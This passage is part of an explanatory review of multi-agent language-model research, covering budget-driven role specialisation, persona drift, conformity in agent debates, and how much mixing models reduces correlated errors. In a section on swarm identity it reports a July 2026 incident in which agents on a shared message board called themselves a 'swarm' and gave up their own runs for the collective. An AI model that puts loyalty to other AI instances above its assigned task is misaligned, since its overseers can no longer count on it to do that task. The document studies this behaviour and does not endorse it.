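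Other groups would split the same total budget equally, giving each agent 350,000 tokens, to show how much specialisation appears without unequal starting budgets. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes that differences in memory alone could give identical agents a stable division of labour, though this is still a hypothesis. If the equal groups produced just as many lasting coordinators and volunteers, unequal budgets would not be needed to explain these roles.

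In the incident, small budgets and hopeless tasks occurred together, so the experiment should vary them separately. At each budget level, the harness would give half of the agents a solvable puzzle and half an impossible one, and tell each agent which kind it had. The volunteering model predicts that budget will affect volunteering among agents with solvable puzzles but make little difference among the others. If agents with small budgets volunteer more often in both groups, they are responding to something other than the chance of finishing their own task.

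The researchers should also vary who can see the budgets. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) did something similar with teams of agents that shared a pool of credits. The teams saw either the state of the whole budget, only their own spending, or nothing. Those agents had fixed roles, so the study doesn't show whether visibility creates roles. In the new experiment, agents in some groups would see everyone's budgets, agents in other groups would see only their own, and the rest would see none. If agents with little left volunteer only when others can see their budgets, recruitment by the others is a likely cause. If they also volunteer when only they can see their budgets, they are probably making the choice themselves.

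The harness should state the remaining budget. In one version of *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the agent has to work it out from the price of each tool call and the number of calls so far. An agent that miscalculates could look as if it didn't care about its budget. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) avoids this problem by showing the agent, after each step, how many tokens it has left and how many it just used. The harness should give the figure without advice, because an instruction to wrap up could by itself change an agent's job. In *Cooperative Profiles*, agents were told to finish concisely when 30% of the budget remained and to finalise their work immediately at 15%.

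To measure coordination, the researchers could count assignments per 10,000 tokens, so that agents don't score higher just for having longer runs. They should also check that other agents acted on the assignments, since orders that nobody follows don't coordinate the group. For volunteering, suppose 60% of agents with the smallest budgets run the risky test and 30% of those with the largest do. If the agents acted independently, about 40 at each budget level, or ten groups, would be enough to detect this difference four times out of five. But one volunteer may make a second unnecessary, so the experiment would need more groups and should compare results between groups as well as between agents.

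Changing budgets during a run would test whether roles follow budgets. Halfway through, the harness could take half of the agents that started with 800,000 tokens and are still running, and cut their remaining budgets to 20,000 tokens each. Some of these agents will probably be coordinators by then. If these coordinators hand their notes to agents with more tokens left, and do so more often than coordinators whose budgets stay the same, the smaller budget is causing the role to move. If they keep coordinating until they run out, the messages and files already in their context may influence their jobs more than the number of tokens left.

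## Can conversation alone give copies lasting differences in perspective?

Conversation can give copies different perspectives for a while, but there is little evidence that these differences last without saved notes or separate training. A copy that has coordinated a project for an hour has a context full of plans, requests and replies. This record may affect how it does its next job, and might also change what it counts as important or convincing. However, agents that talk to each other often end up agreeing.

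### What would count as lasting

Suppose B and C argue about dates in the bank-statement program. B wants the program to reject any file with an unclear date, and C wants it to make its best guess. By the end of the argument, B consistently defends strictness and C defends convenience. Three tests would show whether this has become a lasting difference in perspective:

- Both agents review something new, such as a program that sorts photos. If B is still the stricter reviewer, the difference goes beyond the original question.
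- Each agent works with a new partner. B may have defended strict checks only because C kept arguing against them.
- The harness deletes the conversation or replaces it with a summary, and both agents then review something else.

A researcher should repeat each test and also run the same agents for the same number of rounds without letting them talk. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) uses solo runs like these to separate the effect of interaction from changes the model would have gone through anyway.

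If deleting the conversation leaves exact copies with the same prompt, they can't pass the last test. A model's output depends only on its weights, its prompt and the random draws, so B and C would again be equally likely to give any particular answer, and nobody could tell from their answers which one had argued for strictness.

A summary preserves only what it mentions. "The program rejects unclear dates" keeps the decision but loses B's general preference for strictness, and if both agents receive this summary, they are alike again. A preference saved in a private note can last longer. If B saves the line "Reject a file rather than guess" and its harness loads it at the start of every session, B will still differ from C next week and will keep the preference for as long as the file lasts. But if someone gives C the same file, C will probably become stricter too.

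### What saved notes can carry

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured how far one agent's memory can change another agent. Their simulated world had 50 agents running on one Qwen model. Each had its own persona and a self-written memory, and could talk to anyone on three social platforms. In a separate world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave its memory to twenty other agents, which kept their own personas.

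When given the authoritarian agent's memory, the twenty agents moved about 60% of the way towards it on a set of personality tests. Giving them its persona instead moved them slightly less. The effect also appeared outside the tests. When the researchers restarted a world after two agents had swapped memories and conversation records, the agents' behaviour followed the swapped records from the next turn.

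All twenty recipients had the same extreme donor, so milder notes might have had less effect. The experiment is good evidence that notes can carry a difference from one agent to another, but this difference came from a prompt that gave the donor an authoritarian persona rather than from conversation.

Alisch and colleagues also ran their world ten times from the same starting point. Pairs of agents that became regular contacts in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. The starting personas probably cause these recurring relationships, although the researchers found them with only one model and one set of personas. Reruns could also help to explain differences in perspective. If B becomes the strict one every time, the likely cause is its prompt or position, but if the strict one varies between runs, chance events in the conversation are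 more likely to be responsible.

Notes also have to be in the right place. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 with a persona called Paul. Because of a fault, the harness included the persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session, though the agent could still see the whole conversation. Fraile Navarro recreated this fault and sent the agent one or more automated check-ins, then a message from a person. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by treating Paul as somebody else. When the harness included the persona on every turn, the agent did not fail in any of 20 sessions.

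Conversation could sometimes preserve the persona. After a rich exchange with a person, none of 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else on the next turn, even without the persona in the system prompt. But an agent could also lose the persona without obvious signs. Eighteen agents seemed to have recovered it, but when Fraile Navarro asked them who they were, only one still spoke as Paul and the rest identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that were given the persona on every turn spoke as Paul. A perspective can therefore remain in an agent's transcript after the agent has stopped speaking from it, so designers who want to preserve it should include it in the prompt at every call.

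### Behaviour in mixed groups and groups of copies

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested whether agents in a group chat start to behave differently from one another when nobody assigns them roles. In most conditions, the group contained seven different models, which discussed a fictional project such as a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The system prompt gave each agent only its own name and the names of the others. The study covered 208 runs and 13,786 messages. Two other models marked every message for five kinds of behaviour, including taking the lead, agreeing and giving technical detail.

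An agent's profile consists of five numbers, one for how often it shows each behaviour. El Kandoussi compared the profiles using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two agents' figures for each behaviour and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two profiles. The similarity is 1 for agents that show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 for agents with no behaviours in common.

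Suppose one agent leads in 30% of its messages and agrees in 10%, while another leads in 10% and agrees in 30%. Their similarity is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6. If a third agent leads in 60% and agrees in 20%, its similarity to the first is 1, even though it does both twice as often, because the measure compares only the mix of behaviours.

| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
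| Different models, no list of the other agents | 0.56 |
| Different models, no name for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, neutral names | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty system prompt | 0.89 |

Copies behaved much more alike than different models did. However, different models with an empty prompt were about as similar as the copies, so different weights alone didn't guarantee different behaviour. When agents saw each other's real model names, such as GPT-OSS 120B, they all gave more technical detail, and there was less leading and agreeing. (The rise from 0.56 to 0.68 could be chance.)

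El Kandoussi also ran the agents alone. Only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the differences emerge from interaction. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with. But the share of messages with technical detail, which an agent can provide alone, also fell from 39% to 4%.

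Results from different models can't show what conversation does to copies. A group chat may only bring out habits that each model already had in its weights, and copies have the same weights. The relevant figure for copies is 0.85, from a single, fairly old model. The small remaining difference may be partly chance, since agents normally wrote only about 11 messages per run.

Each run was also a new conversation, so the study can't show whether a difference lasts beyond a single conversation. The five behaviours are better evidence of roles than of perspectives, because two agents might both take the lead while one argues for a cheaper app and the other for a safer one.

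### Ten agents that started alike

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten copies of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any others within five squares, updated a short memory and chose where to move. The agents started with no personas or memories and differed only in name and position.

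The researchers measured personality with a 93-question Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. Before the simulation, nine agents tested as INFJ and one as INTJ, and eight of the ten gave identical answers to every question. After 100 steps, the agents fell into five types, including four ISTJs and three ENTJs. Their memories had also diverged, while their messages clustered around a few topics. Some agents mentioned caves, hills or treasure, none of which existed in the simulation, and these inventions spread to their neighbours.

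These differences would fail the deletion test. Each agent's memory was in its prompt when it took the personality test, so the weights and questions were the same for every agent, but the prompts contained different text. If the researchers had wiped the memories and put the agents back in their starting positions, the original answers should have returned.

Conversation also can't explain all of the change. Almost every agent began as INFJ, and ENTJ became the most common type whether or not agents could receive messages, though fewer types developed without messages. The types may also exaggerate the differences, because the agents started close to the middle on three of the four scales, where a few changed answers are enough to change a letter.

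*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, followed agents for much longer. Six agents with internet access ran for about twelve weeks. They kept memories and wrote files about themselves, which the harness loaded each time they woke. One agent rewrote its file as a greeting to the next version of itself to wake, telling it where to start reading. The agents' self-directed work became easier to tell apart over the first weeks and remained distinct, but in group chat the agents stayed almost indistinguishable.

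The six agents ran on four different models, so some of their differences could come from the weights. Two of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one wrote essays and published a book while the other composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Their saved memories may have kept these interests going, but this is only one pair, and the researchers kept changing the system during the run.

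*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) notes that studies of this kind observe individuality without isolating the mechanism behind it. Swapping the two Claude agents' files would be a simple first step towards isolating it. If the essayist then began to compose, its interest in essays probably came from its original files.

### Do copies drift apart or together?

An agent's behaviour can move away from its assigned persona during a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study that found significant drift within eight rounds. But drift leads to different perspectives only if the copies drift in different directions.

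*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in 57 real sessions, mostly coding. At various points, the researchers copied an agent's context and put unrelated questions to the copy, to avoid affecting the original session. A model that would normally say it has no favourite programming language might now answer "Python". The researchers scored how much each answer sounded like a standard assistant, from 0 to 3, and compared that score with the score for an answer given after meaningless text of the same length. On one long session, the two scores differed by at least 0.3 points for 17 of 23 models.

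The long sessions also included compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier conversation. Across 169 compactions, the score changed by only 0.03 points on average, so summarising did not reset the drift. However, Ding and colleagues got a similar shift when they gave the model text from an unrelated session or shuffled the text of the real one, so the shift seems to come from having any real work in context. Copies with different histories would therefore mostly change in the same way, and a summary of real work might be enough to keep the effect going.

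The size of the drift is uncertain, because five families of judge models disagreed about it and even about the drift's average direction. The amount also varies between recent models, as Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

The topic of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a model's internal activity to measure its drift in conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. It found little drift in coding and writing, but much more in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Copies might therefore drift apart if one spends its run debugging and another discussing whether AI systems have a self. There is less reason to expect this in a swarm that only writes code.

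### The pull towards agreement

Agents in a group can start with useful differences and lose them by talking. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows support the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Xavier, and each knows a different good thing about Yvonne. Each agent sees three points for Xavier and one for Yvonne, but if they pool their facts, Yvonne wins by four to three.

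Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four agents, with 400 episodes for each model. Groups on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups on the other models did so in 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random choice would have given 50%, so the shared evidence was misleading these groups. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people may never mention what only they know, or may not press the point once the others agree. The agents' different information was of little use unless they thought their own facts were worth insisting on.

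Debate also tends to remove differences of opinion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents that started out divided. After twelve rounds of debate, 94 to 99% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected instead. When two agents initially agreed and the third did not, the group often settled on the pair's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

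In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), three copies of one model debated 200 multiple-choice questions, and the debate rarely changed whether the majority was right. The majority was right before the debate on 152 questions and stayed right on 146 of them. It was wrong on the other 48 and stayed wrong on 43.

An agent that gives in may not have changed its mind completely. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that abandoned an answer to join the majority. When the researchers hid or removed the agent's original answer, the activity in all four models still represented the premise behind it. When the answer stayed in view, one of the models, Llama, kept almost no trace of the premise. The remaining premise may not be a private perspective, though, because the question itself could bring it up from the weights in every copy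 that reads the question.

An agent seems more likely to keep its position when it can see what it said earlier. Agents running on a small Qwen model gave in 8% of the time when they could see their earlier answer and 89% of the time when they couldn't. A summary that leaves out who argued for what could therefore make agents more likely to conform.

Conversations between copies also tend to end with messages typical of their model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents discuss 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When both agents ran on the same model, their final messages resembled that model's other final messages more than those of any other model. This happened both when one agent had to support a proposal and the other oppose it, and when neither had a side. The measure covers the general content and style of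 the messages, so we can't tell from it whether the two agents agreed. The result does suggest that the shared weights strongly influence how a conversation between copies develops.

Ko and Geiping cite an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4, the agents moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up mostly of symbols. Pairs of different models also influenced each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' style. Agents that start from different models may therefore sound alike after a long discussion.

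### Differences in the weights

Training can give agents differences that remain after their contexts are gone. In multi-agent fine-tuning, a designer starts with copies of one base model and trains them as they work together. If each copy has its own trainable weights, they can become different models.

The seven apple-game agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* split into cleaners and eaters during training. They shared a fixed base model, but each had its own adapter, which started with slightly different random values. All seven received the same team reward, so cleaning earned no reward of its own. But if an agent happened to clean during a game that went well, training made it more likely to clean again. The process resembles the response-threshold model of insect work, except that practice changes the adapter's weights.

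When all seven agents shared one adapter, the training signals for cleaning and eating pushed the same weights in opposite directions. The team collected an average of 0.1 apples per game, compared with 93 when each agent had its own adapter. In a harvesting game that didn't require different roles, the team did almost as well with a shared adapter (90 apples) as with separate ones (96).

Private adapters weren't enough on their own, either. In another version of the apple game, agents had to write out their actions instead of choosing them from a menu. All seven ate apples, and which agent ate the most changed from game to game.

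The specialists didn't need a record of earlier games to take up their jobs in a new one, so their differences pass the deletion test. The study didn't test them with new partners or on unrelated tasks, and it checked which agent took which role in only one training run. It also measured jobs rather than perspectives, so a cleaner and an eater might still have the same opinions about other subjects.

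Training could also make an agent's experiences last. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) gives each simulated person a written memory of life events and a private adapter trained on them, because written memory alone did not reliably integrate the experiences into the agent. A swarm could similarly train a private adapter on each agent's conversations. B might then remain strict even after losing its transcript and notes. But B and C would have different weights, so they would no longer be copies.

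### Members of a swarm

Conversation may also spread ideas about what an agent is. In excerpts that OpenAI presented after the July 2026 incident, some agents on the message board called the group a "swarm", while others wrote about "peers" or a "collective". One hypothesis is that this language helped spread the behaviour. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm may begin to think of itself as a member and pass the idea on by using the word in its own messages. It might then be more willing to give up its own run for the others.

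*The Artificial Self* supports this with a general argument that an AI system's model of itself affects what it does, and that its self-descriptions often follow the assumptions of whoever it is talking to. An agent might identify with a single conversation, with its weights or with all the instances running at once. Agents that identified with the whole collective might sacrifice individual instances, much as bees die for a hive. Telling a model to adopt another of these identities could change its actions as much as giving it a different goal.

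A rival explanation is reciprocity. Training mostly rewards agents for completing their own tasks, so an agent may help others because it expects help in return. In one excerpt, an agent noted that helping a peer wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a method everyone could use. This fits reciprocity fairly well, though an agent loyal to the swarm could have reasoned the same way. Both explanations may be partly true.

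Researchers could test whether the word "swarm" prompts agents to volunteer by replacing it with "other agents" in every message before anyone reads it. If agents then volunteered less often, the word had probably influenced them. To test reciprocity, researchers could tell some agents that the board will close before anyone can return a favour. The agents that volunteered in July with almost no budget left had little time to receive help in return, which counts against simple reciprocity. But many of them also thought their own tasks were lost, so they had little to lose by helping.

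Neither hypothesis explains how copies would come to see things differently. If every agent starts to call itself a member of the swarm, the copies become more alike. Self-descriptions could make the copies differ only if the descriptions varied, for example if B came to call itself the group's sceptic and C its optimist. B would also need to save that description somewhere, or it would stop being the sceptic when its context was cleared.

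## What does diversity add that more copies do not?

Copies rarely develop lasting differences through conversation, so a designer who wants agents to make different mistakes usually has to start with different agents. In the bank-statement project, A, B and C all read 03/04 as 4 March, and ten more copies would probably have done the same. An agent on another model might have read it as 3 April, and the disagreement would have shown that the date needed checking. Different agents may also be less likely to all choose the same project, as copies often do.

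Diversity helps less than one might expect from the number of different models, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A mixed group may also include agents that are worse than the best one available.

### How many agents is a group worth?

Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity and the group takes the average. Each agent's error has variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread, and any two agents' errors have correlation r. This correlation is 0 when one agent's error does not help predict another's, and 1 when the errors rise and fall together exactly.

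To get the variance of the average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so

variance of the average = σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Sixteen agents with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. Adding another sixteen barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 raises the effective number for the original sixteen to about 3.4.

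The formula leaves out any error that all the agents share. If they all tend to guess 20% too low, the average of a thousand guesses will still be about 20% too low.

Copies' errors are correlated across questions because the same questions mislead them all. On any single question, exact copies working separately draw their answers independently from the same probabilities. If a model reads the date 03/04 correctly 30% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is right about 22% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is almost never right. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

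For votes, the effective number is only a rough guide. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and no two of them are correlated, so the formula gives an effective number of 3. In one such group, exactly one agent is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the rest, so the majority is right 75% of the time. In another, exactly two agents are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none are wrong on the rest, so the majority is right only 25% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together.

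### Two different agents against sixteen alike

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. Their theory treats the agents' outputs as evidence about the correct answer. If X is the question, Y the correct answer and Z₁ to Zₙ the outputs, the usable evidence is the mutual information

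I(Z₁…Zₙ; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z₁…Zₙ)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer before any agent has responded, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely answers, the uncertainty starts at 2 bits. If the outputs rule out two answers, 1 bit remains, so the agents have supplied 1 bit. No group can supply more than H(Y | X), however many agents it has. Each output adds only information that the earlier ones didn't contain, so an agent that repeats another's reasoning adds almost nothing.

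Yang and colleagues call each non-redundant source of evidence an effective channel and use K for the number of channels. They assume that the missing information comes in independent pieces and that each channel has probability α of revealing any given piece. The chance that every channel misses a piece is then (1 − α)^K, so on average at most this fraction of the original uncertainty remains. If α is 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of the uncertainty, two leave 49% and five leave 17%.

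Nobody can count K directly without knowing the answers, so Yang and colleagues estimate it with a measure called K*. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The researchers put the cosine similarities between all pairs of responses into a matrix, divide it by the number of responses and find its eigenvalues λ, which show how evenly the responses spread out in different directions. Then

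K* = 2^(−Σ λ log₂ λ)

Two identical responses have eigenvalues of 1 and 0, which gives a K* of 1. Two unrelated responses have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, so K* is 2. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and K* is about 1.4.

The experiments used three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven tests of mathematics, logic, medicine, general knowledge and common sense. Groups of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated for four rounds. These are the voting results:

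| Group | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, one prompt | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Debate gave similar results, except that groups on one model with different personas needed twelve agents instead of eight.

### Problems with the comparison

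The scores for one-model groups are averages over the three models, but a designer who wanted copies would choose the best model. On the formal logic test, Yang and colleagues also compared the mixed groups with the best one-model groups, and report that the mixed groups scored up to 14 points higher. That figure comes from debates, which made the one-model groups much worse. For example, eight Llama agents with different personas scored 52.4% when they voted and 35.7% after debating. When all groups voted and used personas, the mixed groups' scores ranged from 1.6 points below to 4.0 points above that of the best one-model group of the same size.

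The two-agent voting result is also hard to explain by independent errors. When two agents disagree, neither answer has a majority, and if a coin toss decides, the pair's expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, however different their mistakes are. The diverse pair's advantage may instead have come from personas that improved individual answers, or from the choice of two models out of the three.

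Diversity didn't always help, either. When pairs of different models debated the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they scored 75.4% with different personas and 76.2% without. The scores fit a sample of 126 questions, so the gap is probably a single question. But on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, personas lowered the score of debating pairs from 58.7% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. In groups of four or more, personas helped on both tests.

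K* measures how much the responses differ as texts, and agents can word the same mistake in many ways, so a higher K* doesn't reliably mean more of the kind of diversity that helps. Among voting groups on ARC, a set of school science questions, giving agents personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised K* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

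Variety among the correct responses predicted accuracy much better than variety among all responses. Group size and type explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding K* raised this to 21%, and adding the K* of only the correct responses raised it to 39%. But calculating the K* of correct responses requires knowing the right answers, and part of its link to accuracy is automatic, because a group with more correct agents has more correct responses to compare.

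The theory is limited too, because it shows only that a group with a larger αK has a better guaranteed minimum, not that it performs better. If a mixed group is guaranteed to recover at least 60% of the missing information and a group of copies at least 40%, the copies might still recover 80%.

Yang and colleagues also derive a ceiling for agents that answer separately. A group can recover no more information than the sum of m_b × I_b, where m_b is the number of agents of type b and I_b is the information one such agent provides alone. The counts m_b add up to the total number of agents, n, so the ceiling rises with every extra copy until it reaches H(Y | X), although the paper concludes that it depends on the types of agent and not on their number. If all types are equally informative, a mixed group has the same ceiling as an equal number of copies.

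A mathematics problem X determines its answer Y, so strictly speaking H(Y | X) is zero. The term makes sense only as the uncertainty of someone who can't work the answer out.

The case for diversity therefore rests on the experiments, which mainly used small models from 2023 and 2024. Another test, on formal logic, used two newer OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 mini gained 4 to 6 points from different personas, but its debating groups did worse as they grew, falling from 50.8% with two agents to 42.9% with sixteen. GPT-5 mini's scores rose from 0–6% to 35–55%. The test was multiple-choice, and its initial scores were far below what guessing would give, so the persona prompts may mainly have fixed the format of its answers.

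### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would raise agreement between any two models.

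*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

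The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A panel might still be safer, because a designer can't always tell in advance which judge is best, but it needs nine times as many calls. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help, and lowered the effective number to 1.9.

Copies share even more errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between forecasters on the same model. The table below applies the effective-number formula to groups of ten, assuming that each group's average correlation would stay the same if it grew to that size.

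| Agents | Error correlation | What ten would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Forecasters on the same model (*Preference Optimization*) | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Six models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Only Chen's two figures come from the same experiment, so the other comparisons are rough. Still, mixing models seems to cut the correlation by about half, which makes ten agents equivalent to about two independent ones instead of a little over one.

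A lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. Suppose both accept 20%. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share they both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker may therefore catch more than one from a different model family.

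Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second method of reading the verdicts, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

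Company names are thus a poor guide to whether models fail independently, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues. A designer can learn more by giving the candidate models the same questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 that no model solved. No method of voting or choosing between these models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. Whether every model fails on a question can also depend on its form. When Chen gave models a set of science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to answer 79 of the same questions in their own words, there were ten that none of them got right.

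### Three models and eight estimates

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested averaged estimates, where the effective-number formula applies most directly. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight questions that were hard to look up, 30 times per model. A mixed pool contained ten estimates from each model. The table shows how far each average was from the true figure.

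| Quantity | GPT-5 | Gemini | Claude | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 14.3% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 126.3% | 403.1% | 40.7% | 72.1% |
| Restaurant spending per person | 13.0% | 6.1% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Fuel a car uses in its lifetime | 38.5% | 13.1% | 85.8% | 41.7% |
| Units of blood donated per day | 9.4% | 1.1% | 54.8% | 15.8% |
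| Share price of a digital services company | 15.0% | 17.7% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Share price of an online retailer | 15.9% | 25.6% | 22.6% | 15.0% |
| Subscribers to a streaming service | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The pool was the most accurate on three questions, Gemini on three and Claude on two. Across all eight, the pool's average error was 22%, compared with 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. But without the subway question, Gemini comes first with 12%, followed by the pool and GPT-5 with about 15% each. The pool is mainly useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust on a particular question.

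Brenne and Meske report that combining estimates reduced error by up to 37 percentage points. That figure comes from the pool's answers about the subway and compares the error of the average estimate with the average error of the individual estimates. The error of the average estimate can never be the larger of the two, so this comparison couldn't have shown that averaging did harm. The average of Claude's estimates alone was also closer to the truth than the pool's average.

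The subway question does show how different models' errors can offset each other. The true figure was $450 billion. Typical estimates were about $900 billion from GPT-5 and $1.05 trillion from Gemini, which were too high, and $278 billion from Claude, which was too low. The pool's median (the middle estimate) was $500 billion, only 11% too high, but a few very large estimates raised its average. On the two share-price questions, all three models typically guessed too low, so mixing them could not remove the shared error.

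Each model also gave a 90% confidence range for the true figure. When Brenne and Meske averaged the ends of these ranges, the pool's range contained the true figure on all eight questions, compared with five or six for each single model. Eight questions are too few to say how often this would happen.

### What weaker agents cost

Adding different models often means adding worse ones. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which several models answer a question and others combine the answers. A mixture of open-source models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

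Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* whether the mixture needed different models. They proposed Self-MoA, which combines several answers from the best model. In their version of the test, Self-MoA scored 65.7% and a mixture of six models scored 59.1%. Alone, the best of the six scored 53.1% and the worst 25.4%, so the mixture replaced some of the best model's drafts with much weaker ones.

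Li and colleagues then varied the models and temperatures in about 70 mixtures for each of three other tests, and measured the quality and diversity of the answers going into each mixture. An increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in diversity with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8. Diversity helped when quality stayed the same, but mixing models often lowered quality.

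Mixing equally good models didn't always beat using just one, either. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 66% alone on a knowledge test. Combining six Llama answers gave 71.3%, three from each model gave 70.7%, and six from Qwen gave 69.0%. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started by combining 30 Qwen answers. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points worse than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5.

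These models are old, but Chen found a similar trade-off with newer ones. Across all possible trios of 15 models, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests. Among six models of similar accuracy, however, three answers from different models beat three from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On a mathematics test where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

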